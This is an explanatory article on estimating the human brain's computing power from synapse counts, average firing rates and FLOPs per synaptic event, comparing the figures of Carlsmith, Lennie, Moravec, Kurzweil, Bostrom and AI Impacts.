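# Synapse counts and firing rates in estimates of the brain's computing power

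## How do synapse counts and firing rates become an estimate of computation?

A common way to estimate how much computation the human brain performs is to multiply its number of synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes a signal to another, by the average rate at which signals reach them. Most published estimates of this kind fall between ten trillion and ten thousand trillion events per second. Writers on artificial intelligence have used such figures to compare brains with computers since the 1980s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used one to forecast when computer hardware would match the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar forecast, but based it on the computation needed to do the work of the retina, the thin layer of neural tissue in the eye. The most thorough treatment is Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020).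 Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

In scientific notation, 1e14 means a 1 followed by 14 zeros, or a hundred trillion, and 3e14 is three times that. Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, so 1e14 × 1e2 = 1e16. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, and most disagreements in this field are about whole orders of magnitude.

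### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The brain contains roughly 1e11 neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches (dendrites) that receive most of its incoming signals, and one long fibre (the axon) that carries its outgoing signals. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep ions at different concentrations inside and outside, which creates a voltage across the membrane of about −70 millivolts at rest. Incoming signals push this voltage up or down. If it climbs to a threshold near −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second, measured in hertz (Hz).

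The axon splits into branches, which end at synapses with other cells. A spike that arrives at a synapse can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These cross a thin gap and open channels in the receiving neuron, whose voltage then rises or falls a little. Modellers usually represent the expected size and direction of this change with a single number, the synaptic weight. Learning involves changes in these weights.

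A synaptic event, which Carlsmith calls a "spike through synapse", is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, whether or not the synapse then releases neurotransmitter. Because a spike spreads through all the branches of the axon, a neuron with 7,000 outgoing synapses produces about 7,000 synaptic events each time it fires. Release is partly a matter of chance, and the textbook values Carlsmith cites for its probability at a single release site range from below 0.1 to above 0.9. A count of synaptic events therefore includes many arrivals that have no effect on the receiving cell.

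### The calculation in two steps

Computer scientists often express a machine's power in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations it can do per second. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating-point numbers, which a computer stores in something like scientific notation, as a string of digits and an exponent. Carlsmith gives about 1e14 FLOP/s for the V100, a graphics processor that cost around $10,000 in 2020, and about 4e17 FLOP/s for Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost around $1 billion.

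Getting from synapses to FLOP/s takes two multiplications:

1. synaptic events per second = number of synapses × average firing rate
2. FLOP/s = synaptic events per second × FLOPs per synaptic event

The first line is a biological count with a true value for any given brain, which anatomists and physiologists can in principle measure. The second line rests on a modelling assumption, the number of FLOPs per synaptic event. This number is a judgement about how much arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce whatever matters about the event. Nobody can measure it by examining a synapse, because synapses don't do floating-point arithmetic.

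The simplest estimate counts one FLOP for each spike arriving at a synapse, to add the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Unlike an artificial neural network, this model doesn't need to multiply each input by a weight before the sum, because a spike is either present or absent and the multiplication would only ever be by 1 or 0. According to Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann, most people assume this single-weight model, leaving learning aside. Other modellers want more arithmetic, for instance to track how a spike's effect builds up and fades over some milliseconds. Carlsmith's inputs of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and firing rates of 0.1 to 1 Hz give 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second. With his budget of 1 to 100 FLOPs per event, the estimate is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

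Two estimates can agree on the number of synaptic events per second while using very different neuron counts and firing rates, so it helps to check each step separately. In a short blog post, *What is the Computational Capacity of the Brain?*, Adams (2013) assumed 1e9 neurons with 1e3 incoming connections each, firing at 100 Hz, and allowed 10 FLOPs per spike received. That makes 1e14 synaptic events per second and 1e15 FLOP/s. The neuron count is about a hundred times too low, and the firing rate is at least a hundred times higher than the one Carlsmith uses. These differences largely cancel, so the event count is in the middle of Carlsmith's range. Adams calls the 10 FLOPs a guess, based on what a simple neuron model would need to keep a running sum of its inputs.

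The second step also assumes that a synapse requires no computation while no spike is arriving. Some simulations work this way. The cortical simulator that Ananthanarayanan and colleagues described in 2009, which Carlsmith cites, updates every neuron at each time-step of about a millisecond but updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Other simulations update every synapse at every time-step, so the computation required depends on the number of synapses and the length of the time-step, not on the firing rate.

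A model of the brain might have to include more than synaptic events. Carlsmith's full sum has separate entries for the process that determines whether a neuron fires, for learning, and for other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse through the tissue. Many authors leave these out, arguing that synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of a thousand or more, so events at synapses should account for most of the computation. This is reasonable as a first approximation, but the argument is weaker if the program must update each neuron far more often than spikes arrive at each synapse.

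### Which average firing rate?

The phrase "average firing rate" hides a choice. Number the neurons from 1 to N, and let neuron i have sᵢ outgoing synapses and fire rᵢ times per second. Each of its spikes reaches all sᵢ synapses, so it produces sᵢ × rᵢ synaptic events per second. The total for the brain, E, is the sum over all neurons:

E = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + s_N r_N

Now let S = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N be the total number of synapses. To write E as S times an average rate, that average has to be

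E / S = (s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + s_N r_N) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)

The synapse-weighted firing rate weights each neuron by its number of outgoing synapses. The plain average, (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N, weights every neuron equally. The two are equal if all neurons have the same number of synapses or, more generally, if synapse number and firing rate are uncorrelated across neurons.

An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Take a network of 1,000 neurons of two kinds.

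| | Neurons | Outgoing synapses each | Synapses in total | Firing rate | Synaptic events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, sparsely connected | 900 | 100 | 90,000 | 0.1 Hz | 9,000 |
| Active, richly connected | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 5 Hz | 5,000,000 |
| All | 1,000 | | 1,090,000 | | 5,009,000 |

The plain average rate is (900 × 0.1 + 100 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.59 Hz. Multiplying this by all 1,090,000 synapses gives about 6.4e5 events per second. The true total is about 5.0e6, nearly eight times as many. The synapse-weighted rate is 4.6 Hz, because the active tenth of the neurons has more than nine tenths of the synapses. The plain average can also overestimate the total. If the two firing rates are swapped, the plain average is 4.51 Hz and the estimate is 4.9e6 events per second, but the true total is 5.5e5.

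A neuron's firing rate must be multiplied by its number of outgoing synapses, because the sender's firing rate determines how often spikes arrive at a synapse. The striking figures in anatomy often count incoming synapses instead. A Purkinje cell, a large neuron in the cerebellum, can receive more than 100,000, but that count should not be multiplied by the Purkinje cell's own firing rate.

In *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), the research group AI Impacts points out this problem. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, is a benchmark of how fast a computer can move information through a network. AI Impacts treats neurons as the network's nodes and synapses as its edges, so it needs only the first of the two steps and doesn't convert the result into arithmetic operations. It notes that the average firing rate across neurons need not equal the average across synapses if faster-firing neurons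 tend to have more or fewer synapses, but it assumes that the two are similar and leaves the matter for further investigation. Carlsmith also multiplies a synapse count by firing rates averaged over neurons, so both estimates leave open the size and direction of this error in the real brain.

### The mechanistic and the functional method

The reasoning so far follows what Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's parts and their activity. It is hard to know which details such a model can leave out. Carlsmith concentrates on signals between cells, because a process inside a neuron can matter to what the brain does only if it affects the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. A model that turned the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones could therefore ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. This argument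 justifies leaving out a great deal, but it does not show that one addition per spike is enough, because converting incoming signals into outgoing ones might itself be complicated.

The functional method instead starts with a program that already does the job of one part of the brain, and scales up the FLOP/s it uses according to that part's share of the brain. Moravec's estimate, based on the retina, uses this method. Carlsmith tries it on vision. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that classifies images, needs about 1e9 FLOPs per image. People can recognise around ten images a second, so the network would need 1e10 FLOP/s to keep up. In his middle case, Carlsmith raises this a hundredfold, to 1e12, because human vision copes better with unfamiliar images. He then supposes that the task uses 1% of the capacity of the visual cortex, which he estimates contains 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons.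 The task would then occupy 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and scaling up gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s.

That calculation uses neither synapses nor spikes, so it is a useful but weak check on the mechanistic one. Carlsmith says he made up the key inputs, and other choices he considers give results from 1e13 to 3e17. The comparison itself may also be flawed, because the visual cortex does much besides labelling pictures, and it is unclear what it means for a classifier to do some percentage of its work. He compares the problem to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" The mechanistic method avoids this difficulty, since one can count synaptic events without knowing what they are for, but it requires guessing which features of those events matter.

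### Enough, the minimum, and "equivalent"

Suppose someone got both steps right and arrived at 1e15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith explains what this would mean with an analogy. You want to know whether you have enough bricks to build a bridge across a river where one bridge already stands. If that bridge is made of bricks, you can count them. If it is made of steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, you might conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you wouldn't know the smallest number that would work, because you studied one bridge and not the limits of bridge-building.

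Synaptic events are converted into computation by estimating how many FLOPs would replace each one. A sound estimate gives an amount of arithmetic that would suffice to do the brain's tasks in roughly the brain's way, but a more efficient method might need far less. For example, multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, while a computer does it with one FLOP. This is an extreme case because evolution did not shape the brain for long multiplication, and the gap may be much smaller for tasks such as recognising a predator. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and also use most of its resources. If so, the estimate would be close to the minimum computation needed. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

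Calling 1e15 FLOP/s the "equivalent" of the brain has no definite meaning until one says what kind of equivalence is meant. It could mean the least arithmetic that would perform the same tasks by any method, the arithmetic needed by a model that works as the brain does, or the arithmetic used by the first system engineers build that can perform those tasks. These amounts could differ by orders of magnitude. The second also depends on how closely the model has to resemble the brain, and Carlsmith found no principled way to decide how close is close enough.

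The same problem arises with computers. A V100 performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, but simulating the chip transistor by transistor would take far more, so using the simulation's requirements to estimate the chip's capacity would give a figure that is much too high. We can catch this mistake with the V100 because we know what its designers built it to do, but we have no such specification for the brain. A very detailed brain model could overstate the computation required in the same way.

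Even a computer with enough FLOP/s would need the right software, which may be very hard to write or train. FLOP/s also measure only arithmetic, and Carlsmith assumes that the computer has adequate memory and can move data quickly enough. In practice, memory and data transfer can be tighter limits than arithmetic. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich reported that he didn't have enough memory to store all the synaptic weights for his brain simulation, which would have taken some 10,000 terabytes, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time-step.

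## How many synapses does the human brain have, and how often do spikes reach them?

Anatomists and physiologists estimate the human brain's synapse count and firing rates by measuring small samples and scaling up, because nobody has counted all the synapses in a human brain or recorded all its spikes. The accuracy of both estimates depends on how typical the samples are.

### From a density to a total

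Synapses are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so anatomists need an electron microscope to count them. Because the microscope covers very little tissue, they estimate the total by multiplying either the density of synapses in a sample by the volume of the region, or the average number of synapses per neuron by the number of neurons.

Tang and colleagues used the first method in *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001). They studied the neocortex, the folded sheet of grey matter that covers most of the brain, in five young men after death. They estimated its volume by laying a grid of points over slices of the brain and counting the points that fell on neocortex. They estimated synapse density by comparing closely spaced electron microscope sections and counting only the synapses that appeared in one section and not the other, which avoided overcounting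 large synapses. Anatomists call this kind of sampling stereology. Multiplying volume by density gave an average of 1.64e14 synapses in the neocortex alone, with a standard deviation of 17% between brains. Pakkenberg and colleagues give a similar figure for the same region, about 1.5e14, in *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003).

Synapses start to decay soon after death, which could make counts from post-mortem brains too low, but this probably isn't a large source of error. Tang and colleagues tested it on a dog, a cow and three pigs, whose brains they stored as mortuaries store human bodies. After two days, synapse density had fallen by 3.9%. The drop was not statistically significant, although five animals are too few to rule out a somewhat larger loss. In *Volume electron microscopy reveals 3D synaptic nanoarchitecture in postmortem human prefrontal cortex*, Glausier, Bouchet-Marquis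 and colleagues (2024) found that the fine structure of synapses in post-mortem tissue closely matched that in experimental tissue that had not decayed.

Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, mapped 1.05 cubic millimetres of cortex from the temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman. Surgeons had removed the tissue to reach the source of her epilepsy. Software found 149.9 million synapses. The team checked a selection of axons by hand and found that the software had missed 11% of excitatory synapses, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and 35% of inhibitory ones, which make it less likely to fire. About 3% of its detections were false. After correcting for these errors and for synapses assigned to the wrong type, the team estimated a total of 152.8 million.

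Scaling this up requires a volume for the whole neocortex. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, multiplies an average surface area of 190,000 mm² by a thickness of 2.5 mm to get 475,000 mm³. The estimate is then:

- density = 152.8 million / 1.05 mm³ ≈ 1.46e8 synapses per mm³
- total = 1.46e8 × 475,000 ≈ 6.9e13 synapses

This is less than half the count by Tang and colleagues, partly because the sample includes some white matter, which consists mostly of long-range axons and has few synapses. But even if white matter made up a quarter of the sample, correcting for it would raise the total only to 9.2e13.

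The sample also had only about 16,000 neurons per mm³, a third less than earlier estimates for human temporal cortex. At that density the whole neocortex would have only 7.6 billion neurons, while a review, *The uniqueness of the human brain*, gives 16 billion for the cerebral cortex. The second method instead gives 1.5e14 synapses from the same tissue, in line with the older counts. It divides the sample's 152.8 million synapses by its 16,087 neurons, which gives about 9,500 per neuron, and multiplies that by 16 billion neurons. The close match may be partly luck, because one fragment can't represent the whole neocortex, and Shapson-Coe and colleagues could not exclude subtle effects of epilepsy or its treatment.

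Other samples have higher densities. *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979) reports about 1.1e9 synapses per mm³ in one layer of the frontal lobe. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports counts that work out to about 5e8 per mm³ in the layers nearest the surface of the entorhinal cortex, a region near the hippocampus. *Corpora amylacea and synaptic organization in the human brain* gives 3.3e8 to 4.7e8 per mm³ for brains with corpora amylacea, small deposits that build up with age. The table multiplies each density by Lennie's volume.

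| Source | Tissue | Synapses per mm³ | Total if the whole neocortex had this density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapson-Coe and colleagues | Temporal cortex, with some white matter | 1.5e8 | 6.9e13 |
| Tang and colleagues | Whole neocortex | 3.5e8 (their total divided by Lennie's volume) | 1.6e14 |
| *Corpora amylacea and synaptic organization in the human brain* | Layer 3 | 3.3e8–4.7e8 | 1.6e14–2.2e14 |
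| *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* | Entorhinal cortex, excluding cell bodies and blood vessels | about 5e8 | 2.4e14 |
| Lennie, from earlier literature | Neocortex | 7e8 | 3.3e14 |
| *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* | Layer 3 of frontal cortex | 1.1e9 | 5.2e14 |

The count by Tang and colleagues deserves the most weight, because they sampled all four major regions of the neocortex and measured the volume in the same brains. The entorhinal figure is too high for whole tissue because the sampled volume excluded cell bodies and blood vessels. Age matters much less than the choice of sample. The 1979 study found that synapse density was constant from age 16 to 72 and about 13% lower in four brains aged 74 to 90. *Structural changes that occur during normal aging of primate cerebral hemispheres* (Peters, 2002) also describes a loss of synapses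 in the outermost layer of the cortex, without a significant loss of neurons.

### Where the range of 1e14 to 1e15 comes from

The usual estimate for the whole brain is 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. It comes from multiplying 1e11 neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, the average given in a textbook that Carlsmith cites. The tenfold range comes from the textbook's per-neuron figure, not from differences between whole-brain counts.

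The number of neurons is much less uncertain. The standard figure of 86 billion comes from a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues, who broke brain tissue down into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei and counted those with a neuronal marker. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that they studied only four brains, all from men, and calculates a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the average. The only other whole-brain study he found used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84 and gave an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Differences in age, brain size or laboratory practice might explain the gap, but Goriely found no conclusive evidence.

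Roberto Lent, whose group did the study of women, replied in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He defends the figure but recommends using it with caution, and he stresses how hard it is to study human brains after death. Goriely is right that four brains can't justify a figure as precise as 86 billion, but even his full range, 61 to 99 billion, spans less than a factor of two.

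An average synapse count that applies to all these neurons is harder to find. Many authors use 7,000 per neuron, which comes from studies of the neocortex. *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, an entry in BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological measurements, quotes the source as giving about 20 billion neocortical neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or roughly 1.5e14 in all. Applying 7,000 to all 86 billion neurons would give 6e14. Some higher figures are hard to trace. Another BioNumbers entry gives 3.6e14 synapses for the cortex, based on 29,800 per neuron, and notes that the paper cited for 29,800 doesn't contain that number.

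Most of the brain's neurons, roughly 70 billion, are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Nearly all are granule cells, tiny neurons that receive only a handful of synapses each. At five synapses each, 70 billion granule cells would receive 3.5e11 synapses, a fraction of 1% of the neocortical total. Granule cell axons supply most of the inputs to Purkinje cells, which can receive up to 200,000 synapses each but number only in the tens of millions. At 200,000 synapses each, 30 million Purkinje cells would add 6e12. These rough estimates leave out other cell types, but they suggest that the cerebellum has far fewer synapses than the neocortex.

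AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* found no convincing measurements of synaptic density outside the cerebral cortex, so it extrapolates from about 1.4e14 synapses in the neocortex. It takes the neocortex to be 80% of the brain's volume and 44% of its energy use. The whole brain would then have about 1.8e14 synapses if they are distributed in proportion to volume, or 3.2e14 if they are distributed in proportion to energy use. The 80% comes from measurements that put the neocortex at about 1,000 cm³, twice Lennie's figure. With his figure, the neocortex would be 37% of the brain's volume and the total would be 3.8e14, but this is probably too high because much of the remaining volume is white matter, which has few synapses.

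For the brain to have 1e15 synapses, its 86 billion neurons, including granule cells, would need to average nearly 12,000 each. Synapse counts from the neocortex make a total of a few times 1e14 much more likely.

### What electrodes record, and what they miss

Neurons can fire very fast for short periods. A study that Carlsmith cites found that one class of inhibitory neuron reached 338 spikes per second in slices of human cortex. Average rates in living brains are much lower, usually between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and the experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10.

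Most recordings of single neurons come from animals. Human recordings come mainly from patients with conditions such as epilepsy, and their doctors choose where the electrodes go. In both cases, an electrode outside the cells picks up the spikes of nearby neurons but misses any neuron that doesn't fire during the session. Averaging over only the detected neurons therefore overestimates the firing rate.

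In 2005, Shoham and colleagues conservatively estimated that at least 90% of neurons are "silent", meaning that they fire too rarely for the experimenter to notice them. They based this on the fact that electrodes find far fewer neurons than expected from the distance at which they can detect spikes. They also gave exceptions, including inhibitory interneurons and Purkinje cells, which are active. Kerr and colleagues used both electrodes and optical imaging in rat cortex and found firing rates below 0.1 Hz.

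AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* divides firing rates recorded in the visual system by ten, because the experimenters had kept only cells that responded to visual stimuli. In one study, neurons averaged 3 to 4 Hz in anaesthetised cats and 14 to 18 Hz in awake macaques, which gives a corrected range of 0.3 to 1.8 Hz. The correction is rough, because the proportion of silent neurons varies between brain regions and experimenters select cells in different ways.

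### Lennie's energy argument

Lennie avoids this bias by working from the brain's energy supply. Each spike lets ions flow across cell membranes, and the neuron must spend energy to pump them back. Knowing the energy available and the cost of a spike, one can calculate how many spikes the neocortex can afford:

1. **Total supply.** Brain scans show that each gram of cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per minute. One glucose molecule yields about 30 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. For 475 grams of neocortex, that makes 3.4e21 ATP molecules per minute.
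2. **Ion pumping.** A drug that blocks the main ion pump reduces energy use by about half, so pumping takes about 1.7e21.
3. **Resting costs.** Neurons and their supporting cells spend 1.3e21 on maintaining their resting voltage. That leaves 3.9e20 per minute for spikes.
4. **Cost of one spike.** Lennie starts from figures that Attwell and Laughlin published for rodents in 2001, and scales them up for the longer branches and more numerous synapses of human neurons. Pumping out the ions from one spike takes 2.2e9 ATP molecules, more than half of them for its effects at the synapses.
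5. **Average rate.** Dividing 3.9e20 by 60 seconds, by 2.2e9 ATP per spike and by 1.9e10 neurons gives 0.16 Hz.

Lennie also gives a figure of 2.4e9 ATP molecules per spike, and AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) treats the difference as a small error. The difference seems deliberate, because the higher figure includes the release and recycling of neurotransmitter, which takes about 9% of the energy and isn't part of the ion pump's budget.

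The third step is the most sensitive to error, because it subtracts one large, uncertain number from another. The rate would be 0.30 Hz if ion pumping took 60% of the cortex's energy instead of 50%, and 0.02 Hz if it took 40%. The highest published value for glucose use, 0.60 micromoles, would give 0.51 Hz. When Lennie combined several assumptions that favour a higher rate (less reliable synapses, insulation on a quarter of the axons, thicker axons and dendrites, more glucose, and a larger share of energy for the pump), the average rose to 0.94 Hz.

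Lennie calculates that an average rate of 1.8 Hz in the neocortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. This limit rises to 3.1 Hz if each spike is assumed to use less energy. It applies to the average across the neocortex, and single regions can fire at higher rates. For strongly stimulated visual cortex, he considers averages from 0.8 to 5 Hz, depending on how active the neurons are at rest.

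Attwell and Laughlin had assumed an average of 4 Hz for rodents, more than twice Lennie's upper limit for humans. Species differences could explain much of the gap. By Lennie's figures, a spike in human cortex uses 3.3 times as much energy as one in rat cortex, while each gram of human cortex uses glucose at a third of the rate. But he estimated the energy used by a human spike by scaling up rodent cells, so an error in the scaling would also affect his 0.16 Hz estimate. Researchers also disagree about how much of the cortex's energy goes on signalling. AI Impacts quotes a review by Laughlin that gives a figure of 80%, whereas Lennie attributes 13% to 15% to spikes. AI Impacts calculates that even if essentially all the energy went on signalling, the firing rate would be only eight times Lennie's estimate, or about 1.3 Hz.

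The energy argument also links the firing rate to the synapse count. Lennie assumes 17,500 synapses per neuron, nearly twice the 9,500 in the sample that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped. Using 9,500 in his calculation lowers the energy needed for each spike and raises the average firing rate from 0.16 to about 0.21 Hz. A brain with more synapses per neuron has energy for fewer spikes, so pairing the highest synapse count with the highest firing rate wrongly treats the two as independent.

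AI Impacts extends the estimate from the neocortex to the whole brain by assuming that energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate. If the neocortex has 80% of the brain's volume and uses 44% of its energy, the neocortical estimate of 0.16 Hz implies a whole-brain average of 0.8 × 0.16 / 0.44 ≈ 0.29 Hz. Lennie's volume share of 37% would give 0.13 Hz. AI Impacts combines the energy argument with the corrected recordings, calls both relatively weak, and settles on 0.1 to 2 Hz. Carlsmith gives most weight to the energy argument, so his range is narrower, at 0.1 to 1 Hz. Neither range weights each neuron's firing rate by its number of synapses.

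### Arrivals that release nothing

Release is probabilistic, so synapses transmit fewer spikes than they receive. A synapse with a single release site that works with probability p transmits on average p times per arriving spike. Lennie assumes that half of all arriving spikes fail to transmit. If that were true throughout the brain, 1e14 arriving spikes per second would produce 5e13 transmissions per second.

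Some synapses are more reliable because they have several release sites. If each of n independent sites has a probability p of releasing neurotransmitter, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Five sites with a 20% chance each give 67%. A recent review, *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, describes synapses in the deeper layers of human cortex with large release areas and large stores of transmitter, which would be consistent with high reliability.

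Synaptic reliability also depends on the firing rate. Lennie notes that fewer than 20% of spike arrivals fail in the neocortex when spikes are infrequent and the tissue is near body temperature. His own average of one spike every six seconds is infrequent, so his assumed failure rate of 50% may be too high. Using 20% instead would make little difference to his result, lowering the sustainable firing rate from 0.16 to 0.12 Hz.

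## How did Moravec, Kurzweil, Sandberg and Bostrom, and Carlsmith reach their figures?

Recordings and energy budgets suggest that neurons in the human brain fire 0.1 to 2 times a second on average, but many published estimates of the brain's computing power use rates of 10 to 200 times a second. The estimates differ mostly because they use different firing rates and synapse counts, and less because they make different assumptions about what a synapse computes.

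### Synapses multiplied by a rate

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made one of the early estimates in 1989. He multiplied 1e15 synapses by about 10 impulses per second to get 1e16 synaptic operations per second. Carlsmith, who quotes this and most similar calculations, reports that Merkle also made an estimate based on energy, using the energy a spike needs to travel a given distance and the number of synapses along the way. That gave about 2e15 operations per second, which implies an average rate of 2 Hz across 1e15 synapses.

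In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 1e14 connections by 200 calculations per second to get 2e16 calculations per second. In 2005 he used the same number of connections and a "reset time" of 5 milliseconds, and gave the result as about 1e16. A connection that needs 5 milliseconds to reset can work at most 200 times a second, but Kurzweil counted every connection as working at that rate all the time. By Lennie's energy calculations, an average firing rate of even 13 Hz in the cortex would use more energy than the whole body does.

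In 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed 1e11 neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, a firing rate of 100 Hz and 5 bits of information per signal. These multiply to 2.5e17, which he gave as 1e17 operations per second. The table also includes estimates by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar and the physicist Max Tegmark.

| Estimate | Synapses | Rate (Hz) | Synaptic events per second | Budget per event | Result |
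|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle (1989) | 1e15 | 10 | 1e16 | 1 operation | 1e16 operations/s |
| Freitas (1996) | 1e13 | 10 | 1e14 | 1 bit | 1e14 bits/s, which he converts to about 1e12 FLOP/s |
| Bostrom (1998) | 5e14 | 100 | 5e16 | 5 bits | 1e17 operations/s |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 1e14 | 200 | 2e16 | 1 calculation | 2e16 calculations/s |
| Kurzweil (2005), upper bound | 1e14 | 200 | about 1e16 | 1,000 calculations | 1e19 calculations/s |
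| Sarpeshkar (2010) | 2.4e14 | 5 | 1.2e15 | 50 FLOPs | 6e16 FLOP/s |
| Tegmark (2017) | 1e15 | 1 | 1e15 | 1 FLOP | 1e15 FLOP/s |
| Carlsmith (2020) | 1e14–1e15 | 0.1–1 | 1e13–1e15 | 1–100 FLOPs | 1e13–1e17 FLOP/s |

The event counts before Carlsmith's range from 1e14 to 5e16, a factor of 500. If every author had used 1 Hz, the counts would equal the synapse numbers and range from 1e13 to 1e15. Only Freitas would be below 1e14, because he assumed 1e10 neurons, about a ninth of the modern figure. The others would span a factor of ten, which is the usual uncertainty about the number of synapses.

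Agreement between these authors is therefore weak confirmation. Merkle and Kurzweil both arrived at about 1e16, but Merkle assumed ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil and a twentieth of the rate. They also assume that computation is proportional to the number of synaptic events. As Carlsmith points out, if that approach is wrong, none of the estimates is a good guide. The estimates also use different units (bits, "calculations" and FLOPs), and Carlsmith did not try to convert between them.

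Kurzweil's 1e19 is the exception, because it depends mainly on the number of calculations per event. He allowed 1,000 for each event to cover the complicated ways signals can interact in a neuron's dendrites, and offered the total as an upper bound for simulating a person's mind. His firing rate also raises the figure considerably. At 1 Hz, the total would be 1e17, the top of Carlsmith's range.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* derives a budget per event from supercomputers rather than guessing one. It treats the group's own estimate of 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 synaptic events per second as the rate at which edges are traversed in a network. In eight supercomputers, the group had found a fairly steady ratio of about 500 FLOP/s for each edge traversed per second. Applying that ratio to the brain gives 9e15 to 3.4e17 FLOP/s. The figure of 500 is five times Carlsmith's highest budget, but it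 reflects how engineers balance arithmetic against data transfer in supercomputers. AI Impacts has not investigated whether the brain has a similar balance.

### Moravec's retina

Moravec's figure involves no synapse count at all. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, begins with the million nerve fibres that carry signals from the retina to the brain. Each reports on one patch of the image, indicating an edge or a movement, and the retina handles about ten such images per second. From his work on robot vision, Moravec knew that a computer needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in comparable video. The calculation is then:

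- retina = 1e6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1e9 instructions per second
- brain = 1e9 × 100,000 = 1e14 instructions per second

The factor of 100,000 is the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he had earlier scaled up the same 1e9 by the number of neurons, which gave a smaller figure of 1e13 for the whole brain. Carlsmith dates the 1e14 figure to 1988, but the sentence he quotes for the factor of 100,000 appears in the 1998 text, so the 1988 figure was probably 1e13.

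Moravec argued for comparing the retina with the rest of the brain by size because evolution can produce either a few large neurons or many small ones with the same energy and materials. The retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so a comparison by neuron count would underestimate the computing power of the rest of the brain. Anders Sandberg, who later wrote on brain emulation with Bostrom, replied that the retina and the rest of the brain differ too much in structure to compare by volume, and preferred neuron counts.

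Even the volume ratio is uncertain. Sarpeshkar gives the retina an area of 2,500 mm² and an average thickness of 0.16 mm, or a volume of 0.4 cm³. A 1,500 cm³ brain is then only 3,750 times as large, which lowers the estimate from 1e14 to about 4e12. Carlsmith tried scaling by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and got results from 1e12 to 1e15.

The retinal figure itself may be too low, because the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to changes in brightness and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Carlsmith looked at two artificial neural networks that predict retinal cells' spikes, and estimated that running them for a whole retina would take 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. But predicting each cell's spikes is a different task from detecting edges, and nobody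 has shown that the networks need to be so large. Carlsmith gives these estimates little weight.

Kurzweil also made functional estimates. One used sound-locating software by the engineer Lloyd Watts, which needed 1e11 calculations per second to do the work of about 0.1% of the brain. That implies 1e14 for the whole brain. Another used a simulation of 10,000 cerebellar neurons, which needed 1e8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. Multiplying by 1e11 neurons gives 1e15. This estimate treats cerebellar neurons as typical of the brain, although most of them are granule cells with very few synapses.

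These results don't depend on firing rates, so they test the estimates based on synapse counts better than another estimate of that kind could. They are compatible with Carlsmith's range, but the scaling factors are so imprecise that the results could hardly have ruled out much of it.

### Sandberg and Bostrom's emulations

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) had a more demanding goal in *Whole Brain Emulation*. They wanted to know what it would take to scan a particular brain and build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. Their report grew out of a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford in May 2007.

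They argue that a complete database of the brain's parts, with rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, would be enough for the builders, who would not need to understand how the brain as a whole works. This strategy tends to require a lot of computation, because people who don't know what a part is for can't safely leave it out.

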